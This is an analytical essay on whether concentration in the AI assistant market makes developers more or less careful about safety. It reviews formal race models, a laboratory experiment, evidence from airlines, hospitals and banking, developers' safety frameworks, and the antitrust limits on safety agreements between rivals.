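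## Models and evidence on how concentration changes competition on safety

If bundling gave a few companies that much power over what people see and buy, they would also decide how carefully AI gets built. Economists and AI researchers disagree about whether this concentration would make AI safer.

One side argues that a developer with fewer rivals has less reason to cut testing short for fear that one of them will release first. Three companies can also agree on a safety standard more easily than thirty can, and a regulator with a small staff can inspect them more thoroughly.

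But concentration could weaken safety. If people use an assistant because it came with their phone, its maker loses few customers by being careless. A flaw in an assistant that everyone uses also affects everyone at once. Vipra and Korinek raise both concerns and add that a dominant developer may gain too much influence over its own regulators.

The effect of competition on safety depends largely on what customers can see. Competition encourages developers to be careful if customers can tell that one assistant is safer than another. But if customers notice only speed and new features, developers have reason to rush, and a market with less competition might be safer.

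### Adding teams to a race

Most formal work on the subject builds on a model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016). In the model, several teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random ability, *c*, between 0 and μ, and then chooses a safety level, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

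A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* (enmity) measures how much it minds losing. At *e* = 1, the team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose the teams don't know anyone's ability, including their own. A team that cuts its safety by one point raises its chance of winning by 1/μ points, and winning is worth *s* · *e* more to it than losing. But the team had a 1/*n* chance of winning anyway, where *n* is the number of teams, and in that case the cut only adds risk. The two effects balance at

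s = μ / (e · n)

or at complete safety if the formula gives more than 1. With μ = 2 and *e* = 1, two teams take every precaution, while five teams each choose a safety level of 40%. Armstrong and colleagues also work out what happens when teams know more. With the same values, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's ability | 0% | 60% |
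| Only its own ability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's ability | 42% | 67% |

Adding teams makes the race more dangerous in every row. Knowledge of abilities also makes it more dangerous, especially with two teams. When everyone's ability is public, the leader cuts its precautions just enough that competing is no longer worthwhile for the runner-up. At *e* = 1, a leader that is 0.3 ahead chooses 30% safety, while one that is level with the runner-up takes no precautions.

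More teams can also lower the risk of disaster. If ability matters a lot (μ = 5), enmity is moderate (*e* = 0.5) and each team knows only its own ability, going from two teams to five cuts the chance of disaster from 3% to 1.3%. Only weak teams take risks under these conditions, and the best of five teams is rarely weak.

So the gap between the leading developers matters as well as their number. Three companies can still be in a close race if they keep overtaking each other, as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have done. If bundling removed the weaker developers and left three equals, this model gives little reason to expect them to compete less intensely. There would be more reason to expect that if one company pulled far ahead.

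#### How later work changes the picture

In the original model, the state with even the smallest lead always wins the race. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* drops that assumption in a model of states that compete to build a dangerous military technology. Races are usually more dangerous when a small lead does more to decide who wins. Learning about a rival's abilities can then lower the danger if the states find they are far apart, because they compete less, or raise it if they find they are close, because they cut corners.

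Another model, *To regulate or not* (2019), includes teams that never follow safety rules, whatever the others do. Adding teams makes it more likely that one ignores safety and wins. If each team independently had a 10% chance of being reckless, the chance of having at least one reckless team would be 27% with three teams and 65% with ten.

These models also assume that the race ends. An essay in Lawfare objects that AI has no finish line, and that knowledge leaks so easily that a leader who speeds up often helps its competitors catch up. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), by Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, three researchers then at OpenAI, allows for a race that never ends, in which companies compete to stay ahead. They point out that the further ahead the leader is, the less reason it has to trade safety for speed. They also doubt that moving first is always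 an advantage, since a later company can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes. When being early is worth little, companies have less reason to cut corners on safety.

### When every developer shares the danger

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a disaster hurts a team only as much as the team minds failing. In newer models, a catastrophe at one company also destroys the others, so each company bears only part of the danger it creates.

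Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, uses this idea to compare markets with different numbers of developers. Each developer decides how much of its computing power to spend on making its models more capable. Going slower gives safety research more time but delays the payoff and lowers the chance of winning a commercial prize. Gan measures danger as a hazard that builds up over time, and asks how much hazard a month's delay would have to remove before a developer accepted it. The answer, as a share per month, is

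N · r + κ · (N − 1) · π

where *N* is the number of developers, *r* is the monthly discount rate, κ is how much a head start improves the odds of winning, and π is the prize's share of everything the companies could gain. The first part grows with *N* because each developer counts only one *N*th of the hazard it causes. The second grows because there are more rivals to take the prize from.

| Who decides the pace | Hazard a month's delay must remove | Computing spent on capability | Chance of catastrophe |
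|---|---|---|---|
| Two racing developers | 5.0% | 11% | 53% |
| Three racing developers | 8.3% | 50% | 75% |
| Four racing developers | 10.6% | 95% | 81% |
| One rule for everyone | 0.25% | 0.06% | 6% |

The last column is an illustration, not a forecast. Gan took the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and chose κ so that three developers would race at the speed in that scenario. If the starting figure is 25% instead, a common rule lowers it to 3.8%. The comparisons are more useful than the levels. With one developer the formula gives 0.25%, the same as with a common rule, because a lone company has no rival to beat and takes into account all the hazard it causes. A merger from three developers to two lowers the figure much less than a rule that binds all three.

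Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) reach a similar result with a different model in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*. They divide a fixed amount of resources among a varying number of firms, and each firm splits its share between speed and safety. When there are more firms, more of the total goes to speed. Above a certain number, firms keep racing even though they expect the technology to do them more harm than good. Dziuda explains in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it had dropped out, so it may as well try to win.

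That threshold also matters for policy. Giving each firm more resources always brings the technology sooner. With few firms, it can also make the technology safer, because they have room to spend on both speed and safety, but with many firms it makes things worse. Limits on computing power could therefore make the technology less safe in a concentrated market.

The two papers differ on what a single careful company can achieve. In the Chicago model, rivals should slow down when one firm convincingly promises to be cautious. In Gan's example, when one developer nearly stops its capability research, its two rivals cut theirs only from 50% to 35% of their computing. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%, about a quarter of the reduction that a rule for all three would achieve. How rivals respond depends on the size of the prize, so neither result is general.

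#### Entrenchment as a prize and as a cushion

Bundling enters Gan's model through the prize, and it can raise or lower the chance of catastrophe. If the first company to reach a new level of capability can use defaults and stored data to keep its users even after a better product arrives, a head start matters more. Doubling κ raises the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 81%. If a platform owner instead keeps its users whoever gets there first, less of the market depends on winning. Cutting the prize's share of the total from one half to one quarter lowers the chance of catastrophe to 49%.

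A race becomes more dangerous when developers hope to entrench themselves, but it can be calmer once a developer is already entrenched. Google's position with its phone users fits the second case fairly well. OpenAI has no comparable hold on its users, so it has more reason to hurry while they are still choosing an assistant. Both effects can occur in the same market at once.

#### Too early or too late

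Competition can also make companies too slow to release AI systems. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, study two firms that each decide whether to release an AI system now or test it first. Releasing the system shows whether it is safe, and the firm can withdraw it if not. The firm that releases first gets a larger market share, partly because users' data may improve its product and partly because switching is costly.

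If testing is accurate, the firms learn nothing new from one of them going first, but both may still release early to avoid being left behind, which is a race to the bottom. If testing is poor and the firms' systems are similar, each may prefer to let the other go first and learn from its mistakes, so both may wait longer than is best for them jointly. If the technology is dangerous enough, neither releases early, with or without competition.

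The paper also explains why a monopolist would not necessarily release at the right time. A company weighs its profit against the damages it would have to pay, while society weighs all the benefits against all the harm. If a company pays for a tenth of the harm it causes and collects a tenth of the benefit, with users keeping the rest, its decision matches society's. If it collects half the benefit but still pays for a tenth of the harm, it releases too early. A dominant developer that raises its prices without becoming liable for more of the damage therefore moves toward releasing too early.

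#### People in a laboratory race

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had people make such choices for money. Players raced in pairs for at least five rounds, after which each further round had a 20% chance of being the last. A safe move took a player one step forward, while an unsafe move took them one and a half steps and gave a higher immediate payoff. Unsafe moves also raised the player's own risk of a setback after winning or tying, to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group.

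Players facing a 90% maximum were no more careful than players facing 60%, contrary to the researchers' prediction. Players' general willingness to take risks did not predict their choices either. The researchers then looked for other patterns among the 338 participants in their main analysis. Players were more likely to choose an unsafe move after their rival had done so, with odds about 1.8 times as high in the fullest version of the analysis. Players who had fallen behind also took more risks, but this result was weaker and depended on which other factors the analysis included.

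The findings need replication because the researchers looked for these patterns after their original predictions failed. Every race had two players, so the experiment doesn't test whether more rivals make people less careful. The setback also hurt only the player who caused it. The results still fit the idea that close races lead to more risk-taking and that one company's shortcuts encourage another's.

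### What defaults do to the reward for care

Most of these race models leave out customers who might refuse an unsafe product. As an invented example, suppose 100 million people use AI assistants and each brings in $10 a year after costs. One developer makes its assistant visibly safer, which wins it an additional 5% of the users who are choosing between assistants. If everyone is choosing, it gains 5 million users, worth $50 million a year. If defaults hold 40% of users in place, only 60 million are choosing, and it gains 3 million users, worth $30 million. A safety program that costs $40 million a year would therefore be profitable without the defaults but lose money with them.

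The 40% is close to the third of people in the search experiment who never reconsidered their search engine. But the same defaults also reduce the gain from rushing. A developer that could win 5 points by skipping two months of testing to release a feature first would also get $30 million instead of $50 million. If skipping the tests adds $40 million a year in lawsuits and repairs, it is profitable only where everyone is choosing.

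Now suppose users notice a new feature immediately but see only a fifth of an improvement in safety. Where everyone chooses, the feature is worth $50 million to the developer and the safety improvement $10 million. With defaults, these values fall to $30 million and $6 million. The developer gains less from improving safety, but the gap between the two rewards also shrinks, from $40 million to $24 million. Whether captive users make a developer less careful therefore depends on how much of a safety improvement customers can see and how much the developer would spend on safety for other reasons.

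*Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) models two teams that share a market in proportion to their speed. A team earns nothing if customers catch it ignoring safety. If ignoring safety makes a team 1.5 times as fast as a careful rival, it takes 60% of the market instead of 50%. Leaving aside any final prize and the cost of precautions, the team earns more by ignoring safety unless customers catch it at least one time in six.

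If defaults hold 40% of users, split evenly between the teams, the careless team gets 56% of users if nobody discovers its carelessness and 20% if people do. Carelessness still breaks even at a one-in-six chance of discovery, because defaults shrink the reward and the penalty by the same proportion. But the cost of testing, the threat of a fine and the conscience of the staff now count for more, because they don't depend on winning customers. This is an argument for stricter liability and regulation in a concentrated market. Vipra and Korinek suggest that governments may need to regulate the leading developers rather like public utilities, with safety standards that don't depend on customers being able to leave.

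Askell and colleagues note that even a company with no competitors has some reason to be careful, because people can choose not to use its product. That reason is weaker for an assistant that comes free with a phone, because people pay nothing extra to keep it and may not be able to remove it.

### Can customers see how safe an assistant is?

In many industries, customers avoid dangerous products or pay less for them, courts make companies pay for damage, and regulators set minimum standards. Askell and colleagues expect all three to work poorly for AI. Customers cannot inspect a complicated model, much as passengers cannot judge an aircraft's software. Even the developer may be unable to predict how a model will fail. Many of the people an AI system could harm are not its customers, and a company can't pay for a disaster that costs more than everything it owns.

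Competition could make assistants more reliable for their users without making them safer for everybody else. Someone choosing an assistant has a reason to care whether it gives bad medical advice or leaks their emails. They have much less reason to pay for safeguards that stop a stranger from using it to plan a cyberattack, because the attack would probably hit someone else.

What happens after a failure is consistent with this. In April 2025, ChatGPT's users could see its flattery in their own conversations, and OpenAI soon withdrew the update that caused it. Ordinary users would have had nothing to complain about if a model had instead become slightly better at helping to design a weapon.

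Surveys of opinion about AI in general are a poor guide to whether people would choose Claude over Gemini. In February 2026, 63% of Americans told Pew that AI was advancing too quickly and 2% that it was advancing too slowly, according to figures relayed in *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a post on the forum LessWrong. In an October 2025 Yahoo News/YouGov poll, 53% thought it at least somewhat likely that AI would someday destroy humanity. But someone who thinks the whole industry is moving too fast may use whatever assistant is on their phone and vote for regulation.

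Businesses and governments are better placed to choose on safety because they employ people to check what they buy. In early 2025 Australia and Taiwan barred the Chinese assistant DeepSeek from government devices, citing data security. A bank would also test an agent before letting it handle payments. These checks mostly protect the buyer, so they are good evidence of demand for security and reliability but much weaker evidence of demand for protection against large-scale harm. Developers that sell mainly to businesses, as Anthropic does, probably face more of this pressure than those whose users arrive through a default.

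### What happened in airlines, hospitals and banking

Parts of the argument can be tested over much longer periods in other industries. Severin Borenstein and Martin Zimmerman studied fatal accidents at American airlines between 1960 and 1985. An accident cost the airline's shareholders about 1% of the company's value on average, far less than the harm it did. Although plane crashes are public, they had little or no effect on how many people flew with the airline before the government deregulated fares and routes in 1978, and there was only weak evidence of a response afterwards.

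Passengers' choices therefore cannot explain much of the industry's good safety record. Regulation, insurance and liability probably explain more of it. Askell and colleagues offer the same explanation for why drug companies do not race to the bottom on safety even though they profit from being early. In both industries, the law sets minimum safety standards.

Nancy Rose's study of American airlines from the 1950s to the 1980s found that those with lower profits tended to have more accidents afterwards, particularly the smaller ones. This supports the idea that profitable companies can afford to be careful, and entrenched developers would have the money for careful testing. But Rose compared airlines' profits, not how much competition they faced, and a company can be profitable without a captive market.

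The best evidence that competition can save lives comes from hospitals. Daniel Kessler and Mark McClellan followed elderly Americans who had heart attacks between 1985 and 1994. By 1991, patients in areas with the least hospital competition were about 1.5 percentage points more likely to die within a year than those in areas with the most. In England, Martin Gaynor, Rodrigo Moreno-Serra and Carol Propper studied a 2006 reform that let patients choose a hospital while the government fixed the prices. Death rates fell more where patients had more hospitals to choose from, and costs did not rise.

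An earlier English reform had the opposite result. In the 1990s hospitals competed for contracts on price as well as quality, and buyers could see waiting times much more easily than the quality of care. Propper, Simon Burgess and Denise Gossage found that competition shortened waiting times and raised death rates from heart attacks.

The two English reforms suggest how competition might affect AI safety. Most assistants are free to their users, which resembles the fixed prices of 2006 and should push developers to compete on quality. But users can easily see speed and features, as hospital buyers could see waiting times, while much of a model's safety is hidden from them, as the quality of care was in the 1990s. Published safety tests that ordinary buyers understood would make competition more likely to improve safety.

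Banking is the closest parallel to the shared danger in the race models, because a bank's failure can spread and deposit insurance makes others pay for part of it. Michael Keeley found that as American banks faced more competition in the 1970s and 1980s, their protected positions became less valuable, so they had less to lose by failing. They took more risk and held less capital to absorb losses. John Boyd and Gianni De Nicoló later challenged this theory, arguing that concentration can also make banks riskier because banks with market power charge borrowers more, and borrowers who owe more take bigger gambles.

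Keeley's argument also applies to an entrenched developer that expects decades of profit, provided a disaster would end those profits. It applies less well if the developer has become so important that a government would rescue it.

### Platform owners and independent developers compared

If captive users made developers careless, platform owners should have worse safety practices than independents. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, published an expert panel's safety grades for seven developers. Anthropic got a C+, OpenAI a C and Google DeepMind a C−. Meta and xAI got a D, and the Chinese developers Zhipu and DeepSeek got an F.

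The two highest grades went to companies without an established platform, but the pattern is too weak to attribute to defaults. Google owns the most valuable defaults in the world and scored just below OpenAI and far above DeepSeek, which had none. Meta's low grade fits the theory, but Meta also let anyone download and run its models, which the panel may have counted against it. The grades also depend partly on how much a company writes about its own safety work, and seven companies are too few to separate the effect of a platform from that of a founder's convictions or a country's laws.

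The companies' own policies show how competitors' choices could affect their safeguards. OpenAI's April 2025 safety framework let it adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, but only after it confirmed that the danger had changed and said so publicly. Under Google's February 2025 framework, its adoption of the protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. Anthropic's October 2024 policy left open the possibility of lowering its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass a dangerous threshold without equivalent protection.

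A platform owner and two independent developers had thus all reserved the right to respond to a rival's carelessness, much as players did in the experiment. Such clauses are understandable, because a company that keeps expensive safeguards while a rival drops them may lose customers without making the world much safer. But they tie each company's standards to those of its least careful serious competitor. If each rival independently had a 20% chance of dropping its safeguards in a given year, a company with two rivals would have an excuse to loosen its own 36% of the time, and a company with seven would have one 79% of the time. Having fewer frontier developers would reduce this problem, even if all of them had captive users.

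OpenAI's charter promises that if a safety-conscious project came close to building human-level AI before OpenAI did, OpenAI would stop competing and help that project. No company has yet had to act on such a promise, and doing so would raise the question of whether it breaks competition law.

### When rivals agree on safety

In Gan's model, a common rule works better than one company's restraint. This is a reason for developers to make an agreement, but competition law exists partly to prevent agreements between competitors. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, argues that even an unfounded fear of prosecution can deter companies from useful cooperation. In 2024 Anthropic asked US regulators for guidance on what it could safely agree with its rivals. That December, US agencies withdrew the guidelines on collaboration between competitors that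 they had published in 2000.

The risk varies a great deal with the kind of agreement:

- Testing each other's models, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in 2025, leaves each company free to set its own prices and release dates.
- Warning each other about incidents and attacks is similar, as long as the companies don't also exchange their product plans.
- Common technical standards can make safety easier to compare, but companies could write them so that only large developers can afford to comply.
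- An agreement to pause development when a model passes a danger threshold limits what the companies sell, which competition law normally treats with great suspicion.

Felstead points to the Frontier Model Forum as an existing channel for the milder kinds of cooperation. Its members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In March 2025, the Forum announced an agreement to share safety information.

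There is good reason to be suspicious when AI developers agree to pause. If three developers delay their next models by six months, each keeps selling its old model and puts off a very large training bill. In Gan's model, the common rule is defined as the pace that earns the companies the most in total, after allowing for the danger. An agreement that prevents a catastrophe could look the same in court as one that raises profits. In 1978 the US Supreme Court heard a similar case on a smaller scale, in which a society of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids led to dangerous buildings. The court rejected the argument because the law does not let competitors decide that competition itself is harmful.

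Three companies could reach a safety agreement and check that everyone was keeping it more easily than thirty could, but they could also fix prices more easily. If many customers used these companies' assistants because they were the defaults, those customers would have less chance to escape a bad deal.

Governments can avoid much of the problem by making the rule themselves, because companies that obey a law are not conspiring. Felstead notes that the EU's AI Act already sets common requirements for testing and reporting on the most powerful models. Gan suggests treating agreements about safety standards and the pace of research separately from agreements about prices and output, but does not claim that an exemption would be harmless.

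Six AI and chip companies signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026. They promised internal controls, an internal safety team, outside auditors and an independent board committee, and said they would meet regularly to set standards. The accord contains no penalties and no terms on the speed of development. In Gan's model, making every developer devote five times as much of its computing to safety lowers the chance of catastrophe only from 75% to 54%, because developers respond by racing faster. This result is a reason to doubt that audits are enough, but we can infer little from it about whether they are useful, because Gan did not model how well audits work.

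### Many agents on one phone

The EU's order to open Android to rival assistants creates a different conflict, because it brings more competition but also more programs that can read messages and press buttons. Users can leave a careless agent for another, but criminals also have more agents to search for weaknesses.

Suppose one assistant serves every phone and has a 1% chance each year of a serious security failure. If ten assistants each served a tenth of the users and had the same 1% chance, at least one would fail in about 10% of years, but each failure would reach a tenth as many people, so the average number of victims would be the same. If smaller developers were worse at security and each had a 2% chance of failing, the average would double. Even then, the ten would almost never all fail together, while any failure of the single assistant would expose everyone. Ten assistants may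 therefore still be the better choice for harms that a society can absorb one at a time but not all at once.

That benefit disappears if the ten assistants run on the same model. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci note that most AI systems now derive from a few underlying models and may share their faults. In their analysis, this similarity can also make a race to the bottom more likely. If all ten assistants ran on Gemini, a trick that fooled one might fool them all, and switching between them would protect a phone owner less than it seemed. Opening the phone's functions therefore does most for safety if several developers can also keep training their own models.

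Cross-testing would be a useful addition to Google's certification of its rivals. Google could let OpenAI and Anthropic attack Gemini under the same conditions in which Google attacks their assistants. The companies would have a commercial motive to find each other's faults, and published results would give customers safety information they could use when choosing an assistant.
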